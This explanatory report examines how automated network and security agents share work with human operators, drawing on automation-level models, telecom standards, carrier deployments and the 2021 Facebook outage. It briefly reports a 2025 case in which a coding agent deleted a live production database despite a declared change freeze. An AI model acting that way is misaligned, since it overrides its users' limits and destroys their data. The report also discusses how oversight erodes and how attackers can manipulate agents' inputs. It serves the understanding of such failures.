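# How automated agents and human operators share network and security management

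## What an automated network manager does and what is left to people

Automated network management uses software to monitor a computer network, diagnose problems and change the network's settings, with little or no human involvement. Automated security management uses the same kind of software to detect intruders, and it may respond by disabling an account or isolating a machine from the rest of the network. Engineers and security analysts once did most of this work by hand, and they are still responsible for the result.

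In this context, an agent is software that reads the state of a network or computer system, chooses an action, and carries it out or proposes it. It may use a list of fixed rules, a trained policy, or a language model. The operator is the person or team responsible for the network or its security. Signals, which engineers also call telemetry, are everything the agent reads, such as logs, alarms, traffic measurements, health checks, and the tickets in which staff report trouble. Controls are all the actions the agent can technically take, including any that nobody meant it to take.

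### One failing link

In one example, a fibre-optic link connects two routers, the machines that pass traffic between parts of a network. The laser at one end is wearing out, so a small but growing share of the data arrives damaged. The link still counts as up, but file transfers across it have become slow.

The agent first collects measurements. Each router counts the damaged packets it receives, the optical receiver reports how much light reaches it, and test messages sent across the network every few seconds measure delay and loss. The agent then has to group the alarms, which may number in the dozens and come from different places, and find a common cause. Packet loss, for example, can come from a worn laser, an overloaded link or a technician handling the cable. If the light level is falling while errors rise, the hardware is the likely cause, while a maintenance ticket for that cable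 would suggest the technician's work caused the loss.

The agent then decides whether to leave the link alone and open a repair ticket, raise the link's routing cost, or shut the link down. Routers use the routing cost to choose paths, so raising it steers traffic toward other routes. The right choice depends on how much spare capacity the other paths have, because moving traffic onto a full path would create a second bad link. If the agent raises the routing cost, it writes the new number into the configuration of both routers, then measures again to see whether the traffic has moved and the loss has fallen.

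A closed loop is a cycle of measuring, analysing, deciding and acting that repeats without waiting for a person. One round can take seconds, while an engineer on call at night may need several minutes just to read the alarms. However, the loop depends on accurate data about the network. If a test device breaks, the agent may move traffic off a healthy link. A badly designed loop can also react to the effects of its own actions. After the agent moves traffic off a worn link, the link shows few errors, so the agent treats it as repaired and moves the traffic back, and the errors return. Designers usually add a waiting period to reduce this switching back and forth.

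### When the signals come from an adversary

Network management, in the narrow sense, means keeping the service up. A fault such as a worn laser is not deliberate and does not adapt to the repair. Security management assumes an adversary, who may watch how the defence reacts and manipulate the signals it depends on. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warned in a joint report with the Alan Turing Institute that skilled attackers can manipulate the inputs of automated systems to cause wrong decisions of the attackers' choosing. For example, if an agent blocks every address from which hostile traffic seems to come, an attacker can forge a business partner's address and get the partner blocked.

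In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes checking, for every automated security action, whether an adversary can shape its inputs and whether it affects the defence itself, for instance its training data or detection thresholds. Where an attacker may already have influenced the agent's model of normal behaviour, he would have the software provide information and a person make the decision. This matters in practice because more data from the same compromised source will not correct the agent's mistake. The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment.

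Security work also has different time pressures. CSET gives the example of HermeticWiper, malware that destroys the software a computer needs to start, which Russia launched at Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers detected, analysed and named it within hours, but detection alone did not stop the damage, and the malware was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month into the war. CSET does not conclude in its report that people are always too slow. Large file transfers take time, and an automated attacker may go slowly on purpose to avoid notice, which leaves enough time for people to make some decisions.

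Network management and security management involve the same equipment. A sudden loss of packets could be caused by a failing laser or a flood of hostile traffic, and the controls that reroute traffic around a fault can also isolate an intruder.

### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a network may have no single level of automation. The stages match the steps of the closed loop, so the example of the failing link can illustrate fully manual and fully automatic operation at each stage.

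| Stage | Mostly by hand | Mostly automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | An engineer logs in to each router and reads its error counters | Counters and test results flow into one store every few seconds |
| Analysing it | The engineer compares graphs and looks for a cause | Software groups the alarms and names the part that has probably failed |
| Selecting a decision | The engineer checks spare capacity and picks a remedy | Software picks the remedy |
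| Implementing it | The engineer types the commands into both routers | Software writes the new configuration and tests the result |

A company can divide the work between software and people in different ways. It might automate measurement and diagnosis, have an engineer choose the remedy, and let software carry it out. Another company might let software choose the remedy but require a person to enter the commands. Telecom standards go further and assign each task a level of autonomy on a graded scale.

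The division matters because, in the words of Parasuraman and colleagues, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Endsley and Kaber studied such changes in a laboratory for *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people worked through simulations at various levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. In normal operation, automating the implementation stage helped performance most. When the automation failed, however, people who had not been involved in implementation recovered worse. Automating the selection of a decision lowered workload and left people better informed about the situation, but hardly improved performance. Performance was significantly worse when person and system drew up the options jointly than when either did it alone, which should concern designers of software assistants.

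A simulation with thirty participants is not enough to settle how to run a telephone network. Jamieson and Skraaning argue for research closer to real operating environments. They agree with critics that models of this kind may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions have differed frustratingly from real-life observations. The four stages are safer for describing a division of labour than for predicting how well it will work.

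### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe the operator's position relative to the closed loop. An operator is in the loop when the agent needs her approval for each action. For example, the agent proposes raising the failing link's routing metric and makes the change only if she agrees. She is on the loop when the agent acts within preset limits while she watches and can stop or reverse its actions. She is out of the loop when the agent acts and people learn of it afterwards, if at all.

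Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight are really about whether people mean "in the loop" or "on the loop". An agent that waits for approval at every step loses its advantage in speed, as CSET points out, but one that never waits can do harm before anyone can object. For urgent actions, Ghanem favours a compromise in which an accountable person approves a set of limits in advance. The agent acts immediately within those limits, and people audit a sample of its actions later. For anything beyond them, it must either ask first or have no access to the control at all.

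He also describes how operators drift from being in the loop to on the loop to out of it. People check suggestions less carefully when the system is usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Once the software can finish a job in seconds, the approval step looks like a bottleneck and somebody removes it. The organisation may still describe its operator as in the loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop from an information loop. A control loop, in the engineering sense, includes the means of acting on the process, while an information loop only keeps someone informed. An engineer who receives a message for every routing change but has no working way to stop one is only in the information loop.

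A person's role in an automated action should depend partly on the action's blast radius and reversibility. Blast radius is how much of the system one wrong action can damage. Raising the routing cost of a single link disturbs traffic on that link and its neighbours, while a faulty configuration template sent to every router at once may take down the whole network. Reversibility is whether, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the action. CSET contrasts temporarily stopping a service with permanently wiping a user's computer; both are risky, but the service can be restored.

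Ghanem considers reversibility his most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". He cites a 2025 incident in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a live production database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The instruction did not prevent the loss, but a stored snapshot made recovery possible. Engineers can therefore build in some reversibility. For example, they can set a block to expire automatically. Some routers also restore their old configuration unless an engineer confirms the new one within a few minutes. This helps when the new configuration has cut the engineer off, whereas an undo command that has to travel over the broken network is much less useful.

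### The ironies of automation

All of these arrangements rely on a person to handle the cases the agent cannot. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why that person may be badly placed to help. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role, but still leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are checking that the automatic system works, and calling for help or taking over when it does not.

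People need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. Bainbridge describes how a person out of practice at controlling a physical process by hand overshoots and sets the plant oscillating, which has only a loose counterpart in networks. Her points about knowledge apply more directly. People recall what they know more efficiently if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. An engineer who has not rerouted traffic by hand for two years has had neither kind of practice. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

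The operator also needs a current picture of the process. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time and must make decisions with minimal information. Something unusual has probably happened, so the operator also needs more than average skill.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone must then notice when the alarms stop working. Making the operator write a log does not solve this, because people can copy numbers down without taking them in. A harder problem is that if the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person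 can, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, even though the designers may have introduced the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A controller can hold the readings steady as a problem grows, until it can no longer compensate, so Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. With the worn laser, error-correcting codes repair the damaged data for a while, then the agent moves the traffic, and customers notice nothing until the spare capacity is gone. By then the engineer has several old problems to deal with.

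She still held that a reliable automatic response was necessary for failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thought the system should do it automatically. A network that other people depend on is closer to her example of an aircraft in flight, which someone has to stabilise. For slower failures, she suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short time in every shift or practise on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

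### Losing track of the process

Her brief paper reviews other people's studies and has no experiment of its own. Later research called the missing picture situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. According to *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024), passive monitoring reduces situation awareness, even in experienced air traffic controllers. Operators with low situation awareness were much worse at spotting the automation's errors and at telling when conditions had gone beyond what the automation could handle. An on-the-loop engineer has to make that second judgement before she can stop the agent.

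*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a "lumberjack" pattern, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at monitoring and at reacting to failures. Skill decay can then reinforce itself, because people who can no longer take over depend more on the system that failed. However, the paper also cites a study of missed failures and false alarms, which suggests that automation might be the better choice for handling a failure when time is critical, while a person should handle it in most other cases. This is consistent with Bainbridge's exception for very fast failures.

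Agents built on language models add a burden that a plant operator in 1983 did not have. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these agents produce plans, reasoning and records of tool use faster than anyone can review them, and that people who face repeated approval requests stop reading closely, a condition known as approval fatigue. The agents' written explanations may not help, since they do not always reflect what drove the agents' actions. The paper is a position paper whose evidence on agents comes largely from software development, including developers' own reports. Its argument plausibly applies to network control rooms, but evidence from that setting is needed.

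### Three questions for each case

We can compare the following cases by asking what the agent reads, what it can change, and whether the operator can notice, understand and intervene in time.

A description of the agent's inputs covers where each signal comes from, who could falsify it, and what the agent does when it stops arriving. A missing health check may mean that a machine has failed, or only that the network path to it has failed.

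An automated network manager's permissions and software determine what it can change, regardless of its assigned task. An agent authorized to adjust one link may hold credentials for every router, in which case it could disrupt all of them. An account of what an agent can change also includes whether its changes can be reversed, how long that takes, and what equipment the reversal relies on.

An operator's oversight can fail in several ways. An alarm may never reach her, she may see it but lack the knowledge to interpret it, or she may understand it perfectly but too late, because the damage took only twenty seconds. Ghanem suggests ways to measure this, such as timing how long a halt takes in an exercise and planting known faults to see how many the reviewer catches. He adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its work.

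## Telecom networks: dividing the work task by task

Telephone and mobile network companies, or carriers, describe how people and software divide work on a scale from 0 to 5. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024) gives a detailed version for mobile networks. It is the European edition of TS 28.100, a specification written by 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the technical rules for mobile networks.

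3GPP defines an autonomous network as a telecom system that can govern itself with "minimal to no human intervention". It treats full autonomy as a long-term goal and expects carriers to approach it in steps. To describe the steps, it sorts the work into five categories. Four of these (awareness, analysis, decision and execution) correspond closely to the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. The fifth is intent handling, which means turning a goal into rules the system can follow and checking whether the network has met the goal.

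At level 0 people do all the work, though they may use software tools. At level 1 the system shares execution and awareness with them. At level 2 it handles execution alone and shares awareness and analysis. At level 3 it also handles awareness alone, and it shares analysis and decision. At level 4 it does everything except intent handling, which it shares with people. At level 5 it does everything.

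When people and the system share a task, the system usually does it by following rules or policies that people have written, which 3GPP calls "control information". One example is a threshold below which a radio signal counts as weak. 3GPP leaves the exact form of cooperation to each use case, so an engineer cannot tell from the level alone whether the system will request her approval before it acts.

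### Ten tasks in radio optimisation

Network optimisation means adjusting a working network to improve its performance. 3GPP splits it into ten tasks, lettered A to J. People do all ten at level 0, and the system does all ten at level 5. In the table, "shared" means the system does at least part of the task under rules or instructions from people.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
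|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Turn the goal into rules | People | People | People | Shared |
| B. Check whether the network meets the goal | People | People | People | Shared |
| C. Collect data | Shared | Shared | System | System |
| D. Identify problems | People | Shared | System | System |
| E. Predict deterioration | People | People | Shared | System |
| F. Sort problems into categories | People | Shared | System | System |
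| G. Find the root cause | People | Shared | Shared | System |
| H. Recommend changes | People | People | Shared | System |
| I. Evaluate the changes and decide | People | People | Shared | System |
| J. Make the changes | Shared | System | System | System |

The general description of level 2 in the ETSI edition labels execution as Task I, which is the decision task. This is a misprint. The worked example in the annex uses the correct letter, J.

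That example concerns radio coverage. Suppose phones in one part of a town often lose their signal. The system collects performance measurements, reports from phones, the current antenna settings and an electronic map. It looks for areas with poor coverage and classifies each as, for example, weak coverage, a complete hole or a signal that reaches too far. It then looks for a cause, such as a badly chosen antenna setting, and a remedy, such as a new shape, tilt or direction for the antenna's beam. Choosing the remedy is difficult because antennas can interfere with each other and traffic changes during the day.

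At level 1, an engineer finds the problem and works out the new tilt, and the system applies it. At level 2, engineers set thresholds for signal strength, signal quality and failed handovers (a handover passes a phone from one cell to the next). The system flags places where a measurement crosses its threshold and looks for the cause, but an engineer is still in the loop because she chooses the remedy.

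The engineer's role is less clear at level 3. The system recommends a new antenna tilt and decides whether to use it, following policies that engineers wrote to meet the coverage targets. People also judge whether the network has met those targets. Level 3 could include policies that require approval for every change as well as policies that let the system adjust hundreds of antennas overnight.

At level 4, people give the system a target, such as a limit on the share of an area with weak coverage, instead of writing the policies for each step. They also specify how to translate targets into policies and how to judge whether the network has met those targets. The system does the rest, including deciding which antennas to adjust and by how much.

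A mistake in those few instructions can affect many later decisions. For example, if the target is only to improve weak coverage, the system might meet it by strengthening signals that interfere with neighbouring cells, and would then rate the result a success. Engineers would learn of the interference only from other measurements or from customers. Targets can also conflict. The American carrier T-Mobile took part in an industry project on finding and resolving such conflicts, according to its *T‑Mobile Wins Two TM Forum Awards for AI-Native Network Innovation* (2026).

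At level 5 the system also generates the rules for translating and evaluating targets. The carrier or its customers would presumably still supply the goal, since 3GPP describes intent as coming from them.

### One network, several levels

3GPP divides fault management into eleven tasks, including filtering out redundant alarms. Even at level 1, the system can reset equipment, switch to backup hardware or restore an earlier version of the software, as long as people have specified the recovery action. At level 3, it can predict faults and choose recovery actions itself, but only for certain kinds of fault. At level 4, it can set its own rules from a goal such as a shorter recovery time. At level 5, 3GPP makes human supervision of the system's actions optional.

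3GPP leaves repairs out of the classification when it considers them beyond the capabilities of the telecom system. If a laser wears out, for example, a technician has to replace it when there is no backup link and the software remedies fail. A network could therefore reach level 5 for fault management and still need technicians to replace worn-out parts.

The standard has a separate list of eight tasks for installing a new base station, the radio equipment that serves phones in an area. At level 2, the system prepares the configuration from a template that people supply. At level 3, it also decides which configuration to load and makes a test call between two subscribers to check that the service works. A carrier might reach level 3 for installation while its engineers still diagnose most faults by hand. The standard does not cover network planning.

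The automation level can also vary with the part of the network. 3GPP distinguishes automation inside one piece of equipment, within one domain such as the radio network, and across several domains. Automating across domains is harder because the system has to coordinate between them. 3GPP calls the overall level a "comprehensive reflection" of all these levels but gives no formula for combining them. A carrier that announces a level 4 network should therefore name the jobs and domains it means.

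### What carriers report in 2026

TM Forum, an association of carriers and their suppliers, also uses a scale from 0 to 5. Its *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* describes level 4 as the shift from automation that people define to autonomous decision-making. This broadly matches 3GPP's level 4, where the system takes over analysis and decision. Since 2024, 45 carriers have graded their own networks with TM Forum's self-assessment tool, according to *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* by the consultancy Bain. Bain works with TM Forum to link the results to financial performance.

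TM Forum reports that more carriers are declaring and validating level 4 autonomy, but in specific network domains. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* cites China Mobile, an early adopter whose own figures show steep cuts in maintenance costs and repair times.

Surveys give a more modest picture of the industry as a whole. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, produced with TM Forum, reports that only 6% of carriers run highly autonomous networks and projects that 22% will reach level 4 within three years. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence drives autonomous networks, customer service gains* covers a late-2025 survey by the chip maker Nvidia, in which 88% of organisations placed themselves between levels 1 and 3. Only about a quarter of the 1,038 respondents were carriers, so the figure partly describes suppliers and consultants.

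According to *How autonomous operations can redefine CSP transformation*, by the IT services company TCS, TM Forum has found most carriers at level 1 or 2, which the paper describes as essentially manual with some automation. TCS also surveyed 107 carriers with the research firm Heavy Reading, and 48% had taken part in a formal assessment of their level, so some carriers that give a level in surveys may be estimating it. Nvidia, IBM and TCS all sell products or services for this kind of automation, which is another reason to treat the figures as rough.

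In recent deployments, carriers are automating particular tasks. Verizon aims to reach level 4 and plans to install a radio controller from the equipment maker Ericsson across the United States, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026). The controller runs small applications, and Verizon plans to test and deploy one that detects anomalies in cells and another that explains root causes. In 3GPP's scheme these would be Task D and Task G, neither of which includes permission to change the network.

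Two other American carriers described their limits on automation in October 2026 in Reuters' *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*. Jeremy Legg, AT&T's chief technology officer, said handing entire networks to autonomous systems was still "years away" because complex problems need people. AT&T's software analyses trouble tickets to find possible fixes and in some cases carries out the repair. The company also described human oversight of its AI systems, but this concerned access to data. Reuters does not list any network changes that need an engineer's approval.

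T-Mobile lets software adjust antennas automatically to cover the gap when a nearby site fails. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, this system restored coverage to about 66% of customers within an hour and 90% within eight hours, according to John Saw, the company's chief technology officer. He said most customers regained service before the power came back. These are T-Mobile's own figures, and Saw did not estimate how engineers would have done without the system.

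The antenna adjustment is a good candidate for automation because a site without power is fairly easy to recognise, the software can restore the old antenna settings later, and customers have no service while they wait for an engineer. AT&T's complex problems lack at least the first of these advantages. T-Mobile has a different plan for the agents in its network operations centre. It says that its demonstration project "keeps people in the loop" by having agents assist with incidents and decisions, but the announcement does not explain whether a person must approve each action.

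### Permission for one type of action at a time

A company can also set permissions for each type of action instead of choosing one level of automation for the whole network. It might let the software repair one kind of fault by itself but require it to ask before repairing another. For a change that could cut off a whole building, it might require approval every time. As engineers gain confidence in a particular repair, they can remove the approval step for that repair alone.

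HPE, an equipment maker that bought Juniper Networks, sells an agent of this kind called Marvis. It manages networks in offices, branches and data centres, which are usually smaller than a carrier's network but have similar faults. In May, HPE (2026) announced that its networks could resolve problems in real time "without human intervention", which sounds like level 5, though the list of functions is more specific.

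One of them repairs missing virtual local area networks (VLANs), which are separate networks that run on shared equipment. If a switch lacks the setting for a VLAN, traffic from the devices that use it can't get through. According to Computer Weekly's *HPE announces autonomous networking capabilities*, Marvis already offered a "driver-assisted" repair for this fault, and HPE has now made the repair autonomous.

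HPE divides the work more finely for DHCP, the service that gives each device its network address. Marvis can detect and deal with unauthorised DHCP servers by itself. For other DHCP problems, it guides IT staff through the repair, as HPE (2026) explained in a December announcement. In the same announcement, HPE added autonomous repairs for conflicting addresses, network loops and stuck ports. HPE says that rule-based policies govern both the autonomous actions and the operator's approvals, and that the software checks the results of its actions.

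This arrangement lets a company set permission for each task according to how many devices it could affect and how easily it can be undone. Adding a missing VLAN to one switch affects few devices, and an engineer can easily remove it. If the repair turns out badly, she can withdraw the agent's permission to make it without switching off the rest of the agent. With a single level for the whole network, she could not do this unless the carrier had also broken the level down by job.

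Functions with separate permissions can still interfere with each other. Suppose one function disables a port to stop a network loop, and another finds the disabled port and turns it back on. Each repair is reasonable alone, but together they could bring the loop back repeatedly. A company would have to test the functions together to discover the problem.

A type of action can also cover more than its name suggests. HPE's capacity function adjusts the power and channels of wireless equipment, and Computer Weekly reports that it can now go beyond predefined ranges by using patterns it has learned. On-the-loop operators rely on such limits, so a customer who allowed the function when its ranges were fixed might want to reconsider that decision.

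HPE's evidence that Marvis works well comes mostly from its own executives. Rami Rahim, who runs the networking business, said in Techzine's *HPE Networking firmly takes the wheel of the self-driving network* that "robots" proactively address about 70 to 80% of all tickets. His colleague Sudheer Matta said that efficacy had climbed to 80%, dropped to 60% and risen again to 70%. Neither claim comes with an explanation of how HPE counted. An addressed ticket may have needed a person's approval, and the problem may have come back the next day. To decide which approvals to remove, a customer would need to know how often repairs are wrong for each type of action.

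### Whether a level describes supervision

One objection to all these scales is that a level describes what the software can do, while how well it is supervised depends on other things. Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, makes a similar point in TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*: "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted." He asks whether a carrier can establish which agent took an action, what it changed, and whether it had permission.

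The wording of the standard mostly supports the objection. 3GPP defines the level as a description of "autonomy capabilities". It also lists what the management system must let an authorised user do, and this list gets shorter as the system takes over more decisions. For fault management at level 3, the user must be able to obtain the root cause and the recommended recovery. For optimisation at level 3, the user must be able to set the rules for choosing changes, but 3GPP adds no requirement that the user can see a proposed change. The user could still read the new configuration after the system applies it. At level 4, where the system makes all the decisions, the ETSI edition leaves the additional requirements unspecified for both fault management and optimisation.

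The objection goes too far if it means that levels are irrelevant to oversight, because at level 2 a person must choose every remedy. 3GPP also gives human-reviewed decisions the highest authority at every level, so they override conflicting decisions by the system. This rule helps only if somebody reviews the decision in time, and 3GPP does not require a review. Engineers at two level 3 carriers might have the same authority, but those shown each change ten minutes in advance have much more chance to use it than those sent a list the next morning.

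Carriers seem to have little evidence on this question. TM Forum (2026) and IBM surveyed AI decision-makers at 130 carriers and found that 72% believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it. The survey was about AI in general, so it does not measure how well engineers supervise network changes. TM Forum also has an interest in the result, since in October it announced a certification scheme for trustworthy AI with the consultancy Accenture. To be certified, carriers must show evidence of how their controls work in practice.

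Lupo argues that carriers need more than logs and must be able to reconstruct why an agent made a decision. This would help engineers investigate a failure and correct the rules, but they also need to stop a bad change while it is happening. The winning team at a TM Forum hackathon in October demonstrated software for this in a simulated network. According to TelecomTV, the software stopped autonomous operations that broke preset limits and passed the decision to a person. A carrier could use Ghanem's timed halts and planted faults to test how well its own staff stop bad changes.

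The objection also applies to permission by type of action. An engineer can see from a list of permissions what the agent may do, but she also needs to know how its repairs have turned out. If she allowed automatic VLAN repairs in May and has since seen only a count of closed tickets, she has no good basis for deciding in December whether to keep allowing them.

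## Facebook, October 2021: when operators lost access to their own network

Under 3GPP's rules, a decision that a person has reviewed overrides a conflicting decision by the system, but the person still needs a way to reach the equipment. On 4 October 2021, engineers at Facebook (now Meta) lost remote access to their own network. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down worldwide for about six hours. *Gazing into the VOID* (Nolan, 2021) pointed out the next day that people in parts of the world rely on WhatsApp for most of their messages and for payments.

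In its first statement, Facebook (2021) blamed the outage on its own faulty configuration change on the routers that carry traffic between its data centres. The outage did not involve an attack. Santosh Janardhan, the company's vice president of infrastructure, gave a longer account a day later.

### The command and the check

A private network of fibre-optic cable, called the backbone, connects Facebook's data centres. Smaller facilities link the backbone to the public internet, so a request from a phone goes to the nearest facility and then over the backbone to a data centre. Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service to repair a cable, add capacity or update a router.

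According to the longer account by Facebook (2021), a command meant to assess available capacity during one of these routine jobs took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had a tool to audit such commands and stop dangerous ones, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

Meta (2023) later described the effect as draining all the backbone routers at the same time. Draining a router means moving traffic off it so that engineers can work on it safely. This is routine when the other routers have room for the traffic, but if every router is drained, the traffic has nowhere to go.

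It is not clear who or what issued the command. Facebook wrote that the system managing backbone capacity triggered the outage, and *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, interprets this to mean that the system sent the command. An engineer may equally have typed it into that system. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a conference talk by a Meta reliability engineer, attributes the outage to "commands", in the plural. Facebook has not identified the command, the audit tool or the bug, and it declined to tell Communications of the ACM anything more. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tool evaluated the command incorrectly or never checked it.

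### Why the name servers withdrew their routes

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. When someone opens facebook.com, a server called a resolver looks up the address. If it has no stored answer, it queries name servers that belong to the site's owner. It stores the answer for a limited time and then has to query again.

Separate networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes. A network announces which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and routers elsewhere use these announcements to choose a path. Once the network withdraws an announcement, those routers have no route to the addresses.

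Facebook kept name servers at its smaller facilities. Each server announced its addresses through BGP and withdrew the announcement if it could not reach the data centres, since this suggested a bad network connection. This rule makes sense when only one site is isolated, because resolvers can get their answers from a healthy site instead. On 4 October, every site lost its connection to the data centres at once, so all the name servers withdrew their announcements and nobody could reach them, although they were still running.

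The rule depended on one signal, which looks the same at a site whether only its own link has broken or the whole backbone has failed. Sites could tell the two apart by exchanging status information, but they would need a connection other than the backbone to do it. Another option is to leave the last working routes in place. *CAPA*, by Liu, Scott and colleagues, describes how border routers at Google switch to routes loaded in advance if BGP fails. These routes may be slower, but many packets still arrive as long as some path works. A similar rule at Facebook might have kept the name servers reachable, but the apps would still have been down because their data was on the other side of the failed backbone.

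Cloudflare, which runs a large public DNS resolver, could observe the withdrawal from outside. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Cloudflare engineers Martinho and Strickx, describes a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC. By about 15:50 Cloudflare's resolver could not find facebook.com, and the engineers first suspected a fault in their own system. Some other Facebook addresses still had routes but were of little use without DNS. Apps kept retrying and people kept reloading pages, so resolvers around the world received about 30 times as many queries as usual. Cloudflare's resolver handled the load, but Nolan reports that some others did not. The name facebook.com started resolving again at about 21:20.

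These measurements independently confirm the timing and the loss of the routes, but not Facebook's account of the command or the audit tool, which left no trace outside the company.

### Why recovery took hours

The engineers normally reached the data centres over the network that had failed. Many of the tools they would have used to investigate also depended on DNS. Meta later went further, reporting that responders could not open any internal systems, including monitoring.

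Network operators prepare for this with out-of-band access, a way to reach equipment without using the network they are managing. For example, a company might run a small separate network to the control port of each router. Facebook had out-of-band access, but it was down too, and Facebook's account of the outage does not explain why. A backup path can have its own cables and still need the same login server or DNS as the main network, but it is unknown whether Facebook's did.

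APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes*, written before the longer account came out, recommends separate equipment, routes and DNS domains for the systems that control a network. It acknowledges the cost of a service the company hopes never to need, but argues that Facebook could afford it.

With both paths down, Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings are hard to get into, and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Activating the secure access procedures took extra time, and the engineers could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only after that.

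According to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021), employees were locked out of their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. Facebook did not mention badges in its own account, and said that getting into the data centres was slow but possible.

Janardhan thought better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is a reasonable defence of locked buildings and hardened routers, but it does not explain why out-of-band access was lost. Most of the journeys would have been unnecessary if that access had still worked.

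### Bringing the load back

After restoring the backbone, the engineers increased the load gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded anything from the electrical systems to the caches, which hold frequently used data.

Facebook's engineers had practised restoring services in "storm" drills, in which the company deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Facebook credited the drills with giving staff the experience to restore services without another systemwide failure. But it had never simulated the loss of the global backbone, so the drills had not prepared the engineers for being unable to reach the data centres.

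The monitoring systems came under heavy load because tens of thousands of engineers wanted to check on their systems just as thousands of disconnected systems came back online. Meta reports that the load on some monitoring tools reached four to ten times the usual daily peak, and that monitoring worked poorly for several hours. During those hours, engineers could act on the network again but had limited information about its state.

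### Authority without access

The audit tool reversed the usual arrangement, in which a person approves what a machine proposes. Software can check commands well because it can compare each one with the state of the whole network and does not get tired. But engineers may rely on such a check, and this one apparently gave no sign that it was broken until a dangerous command got through. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should make their failures obvious also applies to automatic checks.

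The DNS rule then made the failure worse without anyone's approval. Requiring approval would hardly have helped, because the withdrawals happened within minutes and a person looking at one site would probably have agreed that it was cut off. Engineers had chosen the rule beforehand and were supposed to be able to step in if it went wrong, which put them on the loop. But the fault that triggered the rule also left them unable to stop it. They had lost both the control loop and the information loop, because remote access and monitoring were down.

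Fred Cohen, a security consultant, told Communications of the ACM that "no single act should have this level of consequence" and called Facebook negligent. Johnny Young, formerly a security expert in IBM's cloud division, was alarmed that the audit tool could be a single point of failure. Facebook may have had other safeguards that it did not mention, but they did not stop the command either, so the criticism of the design still holds.

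### Stronger checks on commands

In Google's arrangement, which Liu and colleagues describe in a draft paper, the software that plans maintenance must send each request to a separate layer of software, which has sole access to the equipment's controls. Before any work on a switch, the planning software must request a drain, which moves traffic off the switch. The layer checks whether the requester has permission, whether too many drains are under way across Google's data centres, and whether the remaining equipment would have enough capacity. If capacity would be too low, the request has to wait.

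The limit on simultaneous drains and the capacity check should each block a command to drain everything at once, so if one has a bug, the other should still stop the command. A flaw in the layer that runs both checks could disable them together.

Liu and colleagues found that management operations had caused at least 58% of outages in Google's data-centre networks since 2018. Over five years, the total duration of such outages, adjusted for fleet size, fell by 82%. Most of the researchers work at Google, and they credit most of the improvement in reliability to the new system. They compared outages over time, and they studied networks inside data centres rather than a backbone.

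Subraveti's slides, *Backbone Change Management* (2025), describe similar checks on an unnamed company's backbone. Software handles more than a million operations a year, with humans involved in under 0.5% of the work. It limits how many operations can run within a group of devices and simulates whether the remaining network could carry the traffic. After maintenance on two of three fibre paths coincided and the backbone lost a significant amount of traffic, the company added a review two weeks ahead of planned work.

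The slides also show how such checks go wrong. Some work was missing from the scheduling software, and someone accidentally decommissioned circuits that were in use. Health checks became a nuisance when they blocked changes because of unrelated faults. Engineers may be tempted to bypass checks like that.

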